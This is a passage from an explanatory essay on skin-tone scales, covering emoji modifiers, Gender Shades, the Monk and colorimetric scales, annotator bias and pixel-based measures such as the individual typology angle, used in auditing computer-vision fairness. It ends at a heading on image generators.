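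Miriam Sweeney and Kelsea Whaley made a related argument in the journal First Monday in 2019. In a passage Miltner quotes, they argue that the Fitzpatrick scale lets Unicode avoid naming races while its tones still work as "de facto cultural signifiers for representing race". They also argue that adding tones let Unicode respond to its critics while whiteness stayed at the centre of the design. Sweeney told the University of Alabama's news service that it was "a matter of who calls the shots".

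*Emojis and the Neoliberal Coding of Diversity* develops their argument and adds that Fitzpatrick devised his scale in response to a 1972 Australian study of sunburn, looking only at white Australians. In 2014, a Unicode member gave a similar account, in which the scale began with three types. Neither account fits the scale's medical history, but the criticism does not depend on them, because Fitzpatrick did add darker skin only later, and emoji designers did much the same.

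Whether the tones are race-neutral is partly a question about the people who use and read them, and researchers can test that.

### Who picks which tone

Robertson and colleagues sampled 595 million original tweets from 2017. They found about 13 million emoji that could take a skin tone, and users had set one on 42% of them. The two lightest tones made up 68% of those chosen, and the darkest was the least common worldwide. Light tones dominated even in Africa and Asia, which the researchers suggest may reflect who had internet access there.

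To compare emoji tones with users' own skin tones, researchers asked online raters to look at the profile photos of 10,000 Twitter users who had posted at least one emoji that can take a skin tone. The raters rejected photos of celebrities, groups and animals, and matched everyone else to one of five toned emoji. At least two raters agreed on the skin tone of 4,099 users. More than 80% of users in the two darkest groups had used a toned emoji at least once. When users in the second-darkest group tweeted an emoji that could take a tone, they set one 82% of the time, compared with 52% for the lightest group.

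Most users' favourite tone was close to the one raters had given their photo, though often a step lighter. Users whom raters put in the darkest group mostly chose the second-darkest emoji. They may have preferred lighter tones. They may also have seen different browns from the raters, who worked from one set of pictures while users saw the versions on their own phones. A badly lit photo would also make someone look darker.

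Some commentators had feared that white people would use dark emoji for amusement, a practice they called digital blackface. Robertson and colleagues found 1,729 tweets in which light-skinned users chose one of the two darkest tones, only 0.14% of that group's tweets. The reverse happened in 1,229 tweets, or 0.24%. Sentiment software rated almost half of these English-language tweets as neutral and more of the rest as positive than negative. The low counts suggest that the practice was rare. The sentiment scores are much weaker evidence that it was benign, because a cheerful joke at black people's expense could easily score as positive.

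### What readers infer from yellow

Unicode intended yellow emoji to suit everyone. Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater tested whether they did in *Black or White but Never Neutral* (2021). They recruited 488 native English speakers in London who identified as either Black or White, showed them social media posts with controlled text and emoji, and asked about the author's likely ethnicity. Light and dark emoji both changed readers' guesses, strengthening the impression given by the wording when the two agreed and weakening it when they conflicted. Black and White readers did not differ detectably in how they interpreted these emoji.

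Yellow was not neutral either, since both groups thought it more likely to come from a White author, and the effect was stronger among White readers. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they found this by searching the data for patterns. But readers had only two ethnic categories to consider, so the result cannot show what yellow suggests about an Asian author, for instance, or whether people think about ethnicity at all when reading ordinary messages.

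Yellow's lightness may contribute to the effect. Unicode's suggested yellow has an L\* of about 84 in CIELAB, by the formula used earlier for a medium brown. The women in Philadelphia and San Juan who chose type I, the fairest, averaged 68, so the yellow is much closer in lightness to pale skin than to dark skin. Readers may also have learned to associate yellow with light skin, because light-skinned users leave their emoji yellow more often.

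Readers may infer something from an emoji's colour that the sender did not intend. One woman told Michigan Public (2022) that she used yellow emoji in professional settings and dark brown ones with friends and family, because she did not have the energy to "unpack race relations" at work. The London results suggest that her yellow emoji may lead some colleagues who do not know her to picture a White sender.

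The experiment supports one part of Sweeney and Whaley's argument, since readers treat the tones as signs of race when asked to. The Twitter study complicates the rest, because darker-skinned users adopt the modifiers most, which would be odd if the modifiers mainly served to keep whiteness at the centre. The argument and the finding can both be true, since people may value a feature that lets them appear as themselves and still have to add it to a default that others read as White.

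### What came from the Fitzpatrick scale

In its papers, Unicode names the Fitzpatrick scale as the source of the emoji skin-tone modifiers and matches each modifier to one or more of the scale's types. It adopted the scale's categories, their order from light to dark, and the scale's name.

Emoji skin tones did not take their colours from the Fitzpatrick scale, because it had no standard shades for companies to copy. They also left out the scale's question about sunburn, so people can pick the emoji that looks right. A dermatologist may assign a patient's type, and an anthropologist assigned a tile to match a person's skin, but the sender of an emoji picks the tone and can pick another one for the next message.

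Unicode's emoji skin tones partly preserve the Fitzpatrick scale's uneven coverage. In the Philadelphia and San Juan data, the average lightness of types I and II differed by only 2.9 points, the smallest gap between neighbouring types, while types V and VI differed by 8.3, the largest. Unicode removed the smallest gap by merging types I and II, but it added no tones at the dark end. Companies can space their five tones more evenly, but they can't offer a sixth that other companies' phones will display unless Unicode encodes it.

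Lutz and colleagues are therefore right that emoji adopted Fitzpatrick's categories. They also trace those categories back to von Luschan's tiles, but that link has still not been established. Unicode's records don't connect von Luschan directly to emoji either, as neither of Edberg and Davis's 2014 papers mentions him.

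## Skin-tone scales applied by human raters in computer vision

Researchers in computer vision, the field that builds software to interpret images, need skin-tone labels to test whether software works as well on dark skin as on light. Someone other than the person pictured usually assigns the label, by matching a photograph of the face to a category on a skin-colour scale. The researchers then run the software on all the faces and compare how often it fails in each category.

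Careless labelling of skin tone makes a program look fairer than it is. Suppose that a program misreads 100 of 500 dark-skinned faces (20%) and 10 of 500 light-skinned ones (2%). If raters put a random tenth of each group into the other, the group labelled dark will contain 450 dark-skinned faces with 90 errors and 50 light-skinned faces with 1 error, so its measured error rate will be 18.2%. The rate for the group labelled light will rise to 3.8%, and the gap between the groups will shrink from 18 percentage points to 14.4.

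### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru audited three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They labelled the skin tone of the people in two existing sets of test photographs and found that 80% in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. So they built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the African and European populations were near opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

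Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by skin type instead of race for three reasons. People who share a racial label can have very different skin tones, and racial categories vary between countries and over time. Cameras' default settings also suit lighter skin, so skin tone itself might cause errors. They chose the Fitzpatrick types for their "scientific origins", although they knew that three of the six could apply to people seen as White and that the other three were coarse.

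Three people, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decisions. The labels were not strictly Fitzpatrick types, because nobody asked the politicians how their skin reacted to the sun. In 2020, officials at the US Department of Homeland Security raised this objection to labelling photographs this way in general, in slides on the website of the US Food and Drug Administration. Buolamwini and Gebru allowed for some mislabelling by merging types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker".

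| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's overall figure is an average of its four group rates, weighted by the size of each group:

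0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 = 6.3%.

A customer who saw only the program's overall error rate of 6.3% would not have known that it misclassified a fifth of the darker women. Across the three programs, darker women accounted for 61% to 72% of all mistakes.

About 97% of the darker faces came from the African parliaments, whose photographs varied more in quality than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and the 437 members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else, so poor photographs are not the main explanation. Skin tone alone cannot explain the errors either, because Face++ did about equally well on darker and lighter men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the companies' training photographs may have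 lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender that are more common among darker-skinned women. The audit provides strong evidence that the products failed these women, but much weaker evidence about the cause. Its results apply to the products as they were in April and May 2017.

### Later audits

Researchers have since linked skin tone to how well other technology works, including face recognition and pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on human labels and used it to estimate skin tones in CelebA and VGGFace2, two widely used collections of face photographs. Both had too few people with dark skin, much like the test sets of 2017.

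An audit also needs a correct label for each image, and the labels people choose can vary with skin tone. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examines SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs labelled for visible signs. Among patients with the same disease, the odds that a photograph was labelled for redness were about a sixth as high for dark skin as for light skin. Two control signs, small bumps and scaling, showed no clear difference. Redness may be harder to see on dark skin, or the annotators may have missed it. If they missed it, an audit that uses their labels will count a program's correct detection of redness as an error.

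### How the Monk scale came about

Colourism is unequal treatment by skin tone, including among people with the same racial label. Ellis Monk, the sociologist behind the Monk Skin Tone scale, had studied colourism for years. Monk (2021), in *The Unceasing Significance of Colorism*, argues that comparing Black and White Americans only as groups hides inequality by skin tone. Harvard Gazette's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022) traces the scale to 2019, when Monk's wife was pregnant and the couple wondered what skin tone their child would have. She urged him to develop a comprehensive scale. A Google team looking for an alternative to the Fitzpatrick types later learned of his.

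Google released the Monk scale in May 2022. According to BusinessWorld's *Google unveils new 10-shade skin tone scale to test AI for bias*, technology companies had been using the Fitzpatrick types to check products such as face recognition and the heart-rate sensors in smartwatches. Raters using the Monk scale judge the colour they can see, without reference to sunburn, and choose from ten categories instead of Fitzpatrick's six. The scale is available as flat swatches with exact colour values and as shaded spheres that show raters how each tone varies with the light.

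Monk's fieldwork on skin tone in the United States and Brazil informed the choice of colours. Google's *A closer look at the research* explains that taking evenly spaced RGB values from light to dark brown would have been simplest, but would have ignored how colourism affects different communities. That is a reasonable basis for choosing the colours by judgement, but the exact method is not public, so other researchers cannot repeat or check the choice.

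Google replaced the Fitzpatrick types with the Monk scale, and there is no sign that the scale's categories came from them. The scale may be closer to a ten-colour palette that American social surveys had used since 2003, but neither Google nor the Harvard Gazette mentions that palette, so the likeness is only structural.

Ten skin-tone categories give more detail than two but leave fewer test images in each. *Envisage* (2026), which tests software for previewing the results of cosmetic surgery, divides 65 cases by Monk tone, using labels from an automatic classifier. Five of the ten tones have no cases. A face-recognition score averages 0.87 for the 35 cases with tone 5 and 0.79 for the four with tone 7, but four cases are too few to tell whether performance is worse on darker skin.

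### Which scale people find inclusive

Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, surveyed 2,214 people in the United States about three scales: the six Fitzpatrick types, the ten Monk tones and a palette of 40 shades from Fenty Beauty, Rihanna's cosmetics brand. Respondents, especially women, people of colour and people with darker skin, found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the other two. The researchers found no statistically meaningful difference between the Monk and Fenty scales in how well people felt represented.

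The study detected no difference between ten colours and forty, which suggests that most of the benefit comes well before the fortieth colour, though it does not prove that ten are as good as forty. The result was convenient for Google, which considers it nearly impossible for raters to use forty shades reliably. Monk and Google employees wrote the study, so the people who developed and promoted the scale also tested it.

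The survey is now commonly cited as a reason to switch scales. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two image generators, cites it as evidence against the Fitzpatrick types. But an audit needs a scale whose colours closely match people's skin, and a person can feel represented by a scale that matches theirs poorly.

### How the labelling task affects the labels

Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, reviewed 50 computer-vision papers from 2017 to 2022 in which researchers had labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling procedure, analysed the labels' uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Of the other 41, eight did not name the scale and seven did not make clear who had applied it. In one dataset, everyone turned out to have the same Fitzpatrick type, and the researchers did not change the dataset's composition.

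Four of the papers used racial terms as skin tones. One sorted people into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks", categories that resemble eighteenth-century racial classifications. There is no evidence that the engineers took these terms from Blumenbach, and they may have used everyday racial language. Using racial terms defeated the purpose of labelling skin tone instead of race.

Barrett and colleagues ran an experiment with 165 annotators in the United States, 78% of them White. Each annotator rated six photographs on either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale. The colours ran from light to dark for some annotators and from dark to light for others. Some saw whole faces, while others saw skin conditions with little or no face visible. Annotators marked the lightest and darkest tones they thought possible instead of choosing one category. The researchers used the width of each range to measure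 an annotator's uncertainty and the spread between annotators to measure disagreement.

Annotators agreed more about faces than about patches of skin, but the choice of scale had no significant effect on agreement. They were also somewhat more certain when the scale ran from dark to light. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the less familiar order may have made people think harder, though annotators always marked the lower end of their range first, which may also have mattered. The statistical evidence for this effect was not very strong (p = 0.029), and the effect did not appear when annotators rated skin patches on the Fitzpatrick scale. The annotators' own skin tones had no significant effect, but few annotators had dark skin, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

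Annotators agree better on faces, which auditors mostly work with, but a face also gives clues to a person's race. If annotators share assumptions about what colour people of a given race are, they can agree with each other and still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it because they had no measurements of the skin in the photographs.

### Ratings compared with colorimeter readings

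In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) measured people's skin with a handheld colorimeter. They also used 2,517 earlier readings of people's faces to design the new Colorimetric Skin Tone scale. Its ten colours are evenly spaced in lightness, from an L\* of 70 down to 20, and each has the hue and strength of colour typical of skin of that lightness.

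In the first of two studies, 1,747 people rated their own skin on all three scales. They chose from written descriptions for the Fitzpatrick scale and from colours on a tablet for the other two. Cook and colleagues then modelled how the ratings depended on measured skin colour, race and test conditions.

| Scale | Variation in ratings explained by the model | Change in L\* equivalent to one step | Gap in L\* between White and Black raters with the same measured skin |
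|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | 30% | 14.7 | 4.7 |
| Monk | 57% | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Colorimetric | 61% | 4.9 | 6.0 |

The Fitzpatrick descriptions concern sunburn, so they predictably did worst as a measure of colour. White people rated their own skin lighter than Black people with the same skin readings rated theirs. On the Monk scale, this gap was more than a full step.

Cook and colleagues also measured the CIELAB distance between each colour on a scale and the skin of the people who chose it. For comparison, the left and right sides of the same face differed by about 3.5 units. On a white background, the distance was below 15 for eight of the ten colours on the new scale but for only three on the Monk scale. The Monk scale matched lighter skin least closely. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) points to uncalibrated lighting behind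 the scale's reference colours as a possible cause.

The new scale had an advantage in this test, because the same laboratory had built it from readings by the same kind of instrument. Its colours came closer, as expected. Still, an auditor who wants a rating to correspond to a physical colour has good reason to prefer it.

Participants in every racial group more often chose the new scale than the Monk scale as the better match for their skin when the background was grey, but only Black participants did when it was white. A white background also made people rate themselves about one step lighter on the new scale and 0.7 of a step lighter on the Monk scale, so the background chosen for a web page can shift a whole set of labels.

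### Race in the ratings of other people's faces

For the second study, Cook and colleagues chose four Black and four White people, with two men and two women in each group. Both groups included people with lighter and darker skin. Three cameras had photographed each person on the same day. Each of the 1,523 raters saw one photograph of each person. Half of the raters used the Monk scale and half used the new scale.

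Race affected these ratings much more than it affected the self-ratings. At the same measured lightness, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all placed a Black person about two steps darker than a White person on either scale. On the Monk scale, this gap was equivalent to 17.6 units of L\*, while the measured skin of all the participants in the first study ranged only from about 30 to 70. The photographs could not explain the gap, because the lightness of the faces in them did not differ by race in the same way.

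On the Monk scale, the average ratings of the White people fell below about 5 and those of the Black people above it, although the two groups' measured skin tones overlapped. An auditor who split the scale at that point into "lighter" and "darker" would have sorted these eight people by race. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type to avoid sorting people by race. Their main result probably still holds, since their portraits came mostly from populations with clearly different skin. But a finer audit, with many people of intermediate skin tone, could report a racial difference as a skin-tone difference.

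The exact size of the effect is uncertain because many raters judged only eight faces, and a different eight might have given a larger or smaller gap. But Cook and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people judged the lightness of grey faces differently depending on the race they perceived, so the direction of the effect is well supported.

The raters' own race made less difference. White raters chose tones about 0.3 of a step darker than Black raters did. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026) describes a similar pattern in survey data from the early 1990s, in which White interviewers recorded African American respondents as darker than African American interviewers did.

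Camera differences affected human ratings less than pixel values. The same face could differ by more than 20 units of L\* depending on the camera, but the ratings shifted by the equivalent of only five or six. Raters evidently noticed when a picture was too dark or too bright and partly corrected for it.

### Whether more raters help

Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, are more optimistic about human raters. Working with Monk, they collected 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied lighting, and Monk approved the correct tone for each person. Trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines then labelled the photographs, with five from each country labelling each one. The median label was within one step of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people.

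Ratings still varied with the annotators' location. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India mostly placed one subject between tones 3 and 5, while those in the United States placed the same subject between 5 and 7. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend at least two annotators per image in each of five regions, for a total of at least ten instead of the usual three.

Averaging over more raters evens out their individual differences but not an error they all share. Cook and colleagues had about 250 raters for each photograph on each scale and still found the effect of race. They compared the ratings with instrument measurements, whereas Schumann and colleagues compared the labels with Monk's own judgement. If Monk sees faces roughly as other people do, his labels could include the same effect, and agreement with him would not reveal it.

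Whether measurement or rater consensus is the better standard depends on what the auditor wants to know. Engineers testing whether a sensor fails on dark skin need measurements, because a camera responds to the light that skin reflects. For studying how software treats people whom others see as dark, a consensus of human raters may be the better guide, since people who discriminate by skin tone respond to what they perceive. Labels of perceived tone are misleading when a researcher presents them as measurements.

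In the 2026 dataset from Matias and colleagues, raters often chose different skin tones despite strict instructions. The dataset contains 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people. One annotator labelled everyone on the Monk scale, following a ten-page protocol that prohibited inferences from race or lighting. Two others relabelled 1,000 of the people. On average, pairs of annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one step of each other 88% of the time.

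Two people choosing at random among ten equally common tones would agree exactly 10% of the time and come within one step 28% of the time, so the annotators did much better than chance. But "within one step" is a lenient test, because one Monk step was equivalent to 7.4 units of L\*, almost a fifth of the range of measured skin, in the self-ratings that Cook and colleagues collected. Matias and colleagues also report a reliability score of 0.94 out of 1, which is partly due to their sample having 100 people from each tone. Such scores rise when a sample includes many people at the extremes, who are easy to tell apart. A more typical set of photographs, with most people near the middle, would probably score lower.

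Some auditors avoid human raters. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) measures skin tone automatically, which makes large audits easier but loses human raters' ability to allow for bad lighting.

### Matching faces and matching tiles

An anthropologist with von Luschan's tiles would have recognised the basic step of matching skin to the closest numbered sample.

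| | Glass tiles | Labels for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 36 pieces of glass | usually six types or ten colours |
| What the observer sees | a person, often with a covered patch of skin exposed | a photograph, usually of a face |
| Light | daylight or a lamp at the time | the light in the photograph, then the rater's screen |
| Observers per person | usually one | from one to 25 or more |
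| Use of the numbers | comparing populations | comparing a program's error rates |

When Schumann and colleagues tried out different kinds of experts, the dermatologists tended to estimate the colour of skin hidden under clothing, which earlier anthropologists had also preferred to match. Schumann's team wanted the skin tone that other people would perceive, so they hired photographers instead.

Schumann and colleagues cite von Luschan's chart as an example to avoid, arguing that 36 shades would overburden annotators and probably reduce agreement. Broca had made a similar compromise with his chart. This similarity need not mean that one method derives from the other, since anyone who wants many observers to record skin colour by eye will face the same problem.

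Anthropologists used skin-tone numbers to describe and often to rank populations, whereas auditors use them to judge software. If a program fails on faces with tone 9, the program is at fault. Arbitrary boundaries between tones are also less harmful in an audit, because auditors can find a failure without assuming that their groups exist in nature.

Developers can use a set of faces with skin-tone labels to train a program to sort people by skin tone, even if the labels were made for another purpose. Schumann and colleagues allow others to use their photographs for testing software and training annotators but not for training models, and they acknowledge that someone could ignore the terms. Matias and colleagues saw such restrictions as an obstacle to research, so they made their labels available for training models too.

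## Skin tone calculated from pixels

Software can calculate skin tone from an image's pixel values. It applies the same rule to every face, whereas a person's apparent race can sway human raters, who would also need years to rate a million photographs. But the software relies only on pixel values, which depend on the lighting and exposure as well as the skin.

### From photograph to category

A typical program works in five steps.

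1. It finds the face. The program behind *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, an audit of two image generators, keeps only the largest face if there are several.
2. It masks the skin, which means marking the pixels to keep. The same program locates 468 points on the face, outlines the area they cover, cuts out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, and adds more of the forehead. Other programs use a neural network that labels every pixel as skin, hair, lip and so on.
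3. It converts the skin pixels from RGB to CIELAB.
4. It reduces them to a single colour, often by averaging.
5. It assigns a category, either by comparing the result with fixed boundaries or by finding the nearest colour on a scale such as Monk's.

A plain average of the skin pixels includes shadows and stubble, so Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, sort the pixels into five groups of similar colour, discard the two darkest groups and average the rest. On a face lit from one side, for example, five groups of equal size might have lightness values (L\*) of 70, 66, 62, 48 and 35. The plain average would be 56.2, but the average without the two darkest groups would be 66. Discarding dark groups removes shadows but keeps shiny highlights, which are lighter than the skin around them.

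### The individual typology angle

Many programs then calculate the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50)/b\*) × 180/π,

where b\* is the yellowness of the skin and the last factor converts the angle to degrees. On a graph with yellowness along the bottom and lightness up the side, ITA is the slope of a line from the point where L\* is 50 and b\* is 0 to the skin's colour. Skin with an L\* below 50 gives a negative angle.

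Alain Chardon, Isabelle Cretois and Colette Hourseau introduced ITA in a cosmetics journal in 1991 to describe how white people's skin tans. According to *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, early work covered only angles above 10° and divided them into four classes. Later researchers added "brown" and "dark". The table's last column converts the usual boundaries into lightness values for skin with a b\* of 18.

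| Class | ITA | L\* if b\* is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Very light | above 55° | above 75.7 |
| Light | 41° to 55° | 65.6 to 75.7 |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° | 59.6 to 65.6 |
| Tan | 10° to 28° | 53.2 to 59.6 |
| Brown | −30° to 10° | 39.6 to 53.2 |
| Dark | below −30° | below 39.6 |

The "brown" class covers a range of lightness more than twice as wide as that of "tan" or "intermediate". The Fitzpatrick scale has a similar imbalance, probably because both schemes gained their darkest classes later.

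If a photograph shows skin with an L\* of 65 and a b\* of 18, the angle is arctan(15/18), or about 40°, which is classed as "intermediate". If a darker exposure lowers L\* to 58, the angle becomes arctan(8/18), or about 24°, and the same person is classed as "tan". The change also crosses 28°, which some researchers use in audits as the boundary between light and dark skin.

In practice, a darker exposure also lowers b\*, the yellowness value. If every pixel loses the same fraction of its light, CIELAB's formulas multiply b\* and L\* + 16 by the same number, here 74/81. This lowers b\* to 16.4 and the angle to 26°, which is still "tan". A 24% loss of light is enough to cause this change. That is 0.4 of a stop, a small adjustment on most cameras.

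Yellowness (b\*) also shifts the angle in opposite directions for light and dark skin. At an L\* of 60, raising b\* from 10 to 20 lowers the angle from 45° to 27°, so yellower skin counts as darker. At an L\* of 40, the same change raises the angle from −45° to −27°, so yellower skin counts as lighter and moves from "dark" to "brown".

ITA still works well for its original purpose. *Melanometry* reports that researchers have validated it against stained skin samples and chemical measurements of melanin. But photographs found online lack a spectrophotometer's direct contact with the skin and built-in light source. Matias and colleagues also attribute systematic errors to the formula itself, because it omits a\*, the green-to-red coordinate. Chardon and colleagues had acknowledged in 1991 that other populations might require a\*.

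### Adding hue

Thong and colleagues brought a\* back with a second measure, the hue angle:

h = arctan(b\*/a\*).

A hue angle of 0° is pure red and 90° is pure yellow. Skin normally lies between them. Thong and colleagues divided this range at 55° into a red side and a yellow side. They measured lightness with L\*, with a boundary at 60, instead of ITA, because ITA and hue both depend on b\* and would overlap.

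They applied both measures to two collections of face photographs from the internet.

| Apparent skin colour | CelebAMask-HQ (30,000 images) | FFHQ (70,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Light, red side | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| Light, yellow side | 27.5% | 13.4% |
| Dark, red side | 19.3% | 29.1% |
| Dark, yellow side | 6.3% | 4.7% |

Counting only light and dark faces would not have shown how rare the last group is. In FFHQ, 82% of faces were on the red side, and two image generators trained on it had almost the same imbalance, at 82% and 83%.

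Thong and colleagues also tested software that Twitter had used to crop pictures. They gave it 22,500 pairs of faces, drawn from 739 studio portraits, and recorded which face it kept. They then used the results to calculate ratings like those used to rank chess players. The ratings implied a 61% preference for light skin over dark and 58% for redder skin over yellower. But facial features and other traits in the portraits also varied with skin colour, so this test cannot isolate colour as the cause.

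To isolate the effect of skin colour, researchers used a generator to edit it in 30,000 photographs and ran commercial face-analysis products on the results. When skin was made redder, Microsoft's product correctly classified 69.8% of unsmiling faces, down from 80.8%, as it mistook more of them for smiling. When skin was made lighter, Amazon's product correctly classified 90.7% of men, down from 94.8%, as it mistook more of them for women. These changes are large, but the editing sometimes altered backgrounds and eye gaze as well. If it also made some faces smile, some of the reported smiles were correct.

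The results for face recognition are much weaker. ArcFace, one of three models tested, correctly judged 95.5% of pairs with light skin and 94.4% of pairs with dark skin. These percentages imply that only 285 of the 1,000 pairs were in the dark group, so about three more correct answers there would have made the two rates equal. ArcFace was most accurate on pairs with dark, yellower skin, at 96.8%.

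In the studio portraits, people who identified as Asian were mostly on the yellow side, as Blumenbach's "yellow" variety would suggest, but Black participants were also yellower on average than Indian participants, which his colour names would not predict. "Yellow" here means only a hue angle above 55°. Skin with an a\* of 12 and a b\* of 18 has a hue of 56°. Raising a\* to 14, a barely visible difference, lowers the hue to 52° and puts the skin on the red side.

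### Cameras, light and Kodak's test cards

Thong and colleagues distinguish a person's true skin colour from the apparent colour in a picture. They measure only apparent colour, arguing that this is what a computer-vision model receives. That is reasonable for studying how a model responds to images, but riskier for deciding whether a product fails dark-skinned people. An audit by apparent colour puts underexposed photographs of lighter people in the dark group, so a product that has trouble with dim pictures will appear to have trouble with dark skin.

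Digitally relighting faces changed L\* by up to 6 points, nearly as much as in the worked example above. Hue stayed stable, as the formulas imply, because uniform dimming multiplies a\* and b\* by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. But coloured light, such as light from a warm bulb or reflected off a red wall, can change that ratio and so shift the hue.

The colorimeter study described earlier also found that L\* differed by more than 20 units between cameras photographing the same face. A drop in L\* from 65 to 45, with b\* still at 18, would lower the ITA from 40° to −16° and move a person from "intermediate" past "tan" to "brown".

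Film was also biased towards light skin. In *Interrogating AI Bias through Digital Art*, Gaskins (2022) recounts how Kodak introduced the Shirley card in the mid-1950s. The card showed a white woman and was named after a Kodak studio model. Photo labs around the world calibrated colour against it, so darker skin often looked underexposed and poorly rendered in prints. Kodak later promoted a 1980s film as able to photograph "the details of a dark horse in low light", a coded reference to dark skin.

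Gaskins adds that this biased colour system was "simply carried over into digital images". The use of the cards is well documented, but a link between the bias in film and the similar bias in digital cameras is not. Digital sensors do not share film's chemistry, so the bias would have to have been passed on in some other way, such as by engineers who tuned cameras to the same test cards or to prints that looked right by the old standard. That may well have happened, but Gaskins supports the claim with cultural criticism and names no camera or engineer.

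### Skin colour alongside facial measurements

In *Diversity in Faces* (2019), Merler, Ratha and colleagues at IBM described a dataset of annotations, including ITA, for about 970,000 face photographs. They wanted developers to be able to check whether training data covered the variety of human faces. In six of the eight existing collections they compared, more than 80% of faces were in the lighter group, although the collections defined "lighter" differently.

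Merler and colleagues thought age, gender and skin colour were not enough to describe the variety of human faces, so they used ten "coding schemes". Three described the proportions of the face and head using craniofacial distances, areas and ratios. The others covered symmetry, contrast between facial features and surrounding skin, skin colour, age, gender, human annotators' impressions, and pose and resolution. They preferred schemes that produced continuous numbers to ones that only sorted faces into categories.

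A file that records skin colour next to head measurements looks much like an anthropologist's form. The measurements have a documented origin in anthropometry, the measurement of the human body. Merler and colleagues took their distances from L. G. Farkas's *Anthropometry of the Head and Face* (1994), and their areas from a 2005 study by Farkas and others that compared faces in "various ethnic groups/races". They do not trace Farkas's methods further back, so their paper is not evidence that the measurements descend from Morton's work on skulls or other nineteenth-century racial science.

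Merler and colleagues cite Chardon's 1991 paper on tanning for the skin-colour measure, and nothing connects that paper with von Luschan's tiles. So although IBM's combination of skin colour and head measurements resembles the old forms, the two measures came from different sources.

Merler and colleagues also had a different purpose. They wanted to find gaps in datasets and did not rank anyone, but a developer could use the same numbers to sort people by ancestry. The researchers also needed much less cooperation from their subjects than an anthropologist measuring people with calipers. They took the pictures from a collection of 100 million items that users had uploaded to the photo site Flickr, many with licences that allow reuse. The photographer normally grants such a licence and may not have asked the people in the picture.

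Thong and colleagues state that they based their later method for extracting skin colour on IBM's. They used groups of similar pixels instead of the facial landmarks IBM relied on, so that the method would also work on faces turned to the side.

### Learning skin tone from whole pictures

SkinToneNet, a neural network that Matias and colleagues trained on their human labels, predicts one of the ten Monk tones from the whole photograph, without a skin mask. For comparison, the team built a conventional program that uses a mask to isolate the skin and classifies it by colour statistics. Each cell in the table below gives the share of predictions that were exactly right, then the share that were within one tone.

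| Test photographs | Colour statistics | SkinToneNet |
|---|---|---|
| New people from the team's dataset | 34% / 72% | 43% / 87% |
| Photographs with tones approved by Monk | 14% / 40% | 40% / 86% |
| FACET, a set for testing fairness | 18% / 49% | 27% / 70% |
| Random guessing | 10% / 28% | 10% / 28% |

SkinToneNet is clearly better, though it identifies the exact tone only about a quarter of the time on FACET. The colour program's figures for another dataset cannot be right, because the reported share of results within one tone, which should include exact matches, is lower than the share of exact matches.

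Matias and colleagues also explain why some earlier classifiers scored as high as 99%. If photographs of the same person appear in both the training and the test data, a program can recognise the person and reuse the label from training. When they allowed this overlap, SkinToneNet's accuracy, averaged over the ten tones, was 91%, but it was only 36% on people who were not in the training data. The colour program's accuracy dropped from 89% to 17%.

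Giving SkinToneNet the whole picture instead of only the skin raised its within-one score from 76% to 90%, with rare tones given extra weight. Matias and colleagues suggest that the surroundings help it allow for the lighting. The model may also use unwanted clues. Most of the people with tones 7 to 10 came from one collection of African faces, so it could partly have learned to recognise that collection's cameras and backgrounds. Its results on outside datasets suggest this is not the whole explanation, but they do not rule out that it infers tone from facial features associated with race, as human raters seem to. Maps of the image areas that most affected its answers centred on the face, which is consistent with both that and the lighting explanation.

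Matias and colleagues found a shortage of dark skin in popular face datasets. Tones 6 to 10 were scarce even in FACET and FairFace, which researchers had built to test or improve fairness. The shortage is probably real, since it also appears with other methods, but the exact shares are uncertain because the classifier is so often one tone off. The team treats 10% of people in each tone as the ideal, which suits an error test but does not describe any real population.

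### What image generators draw by default

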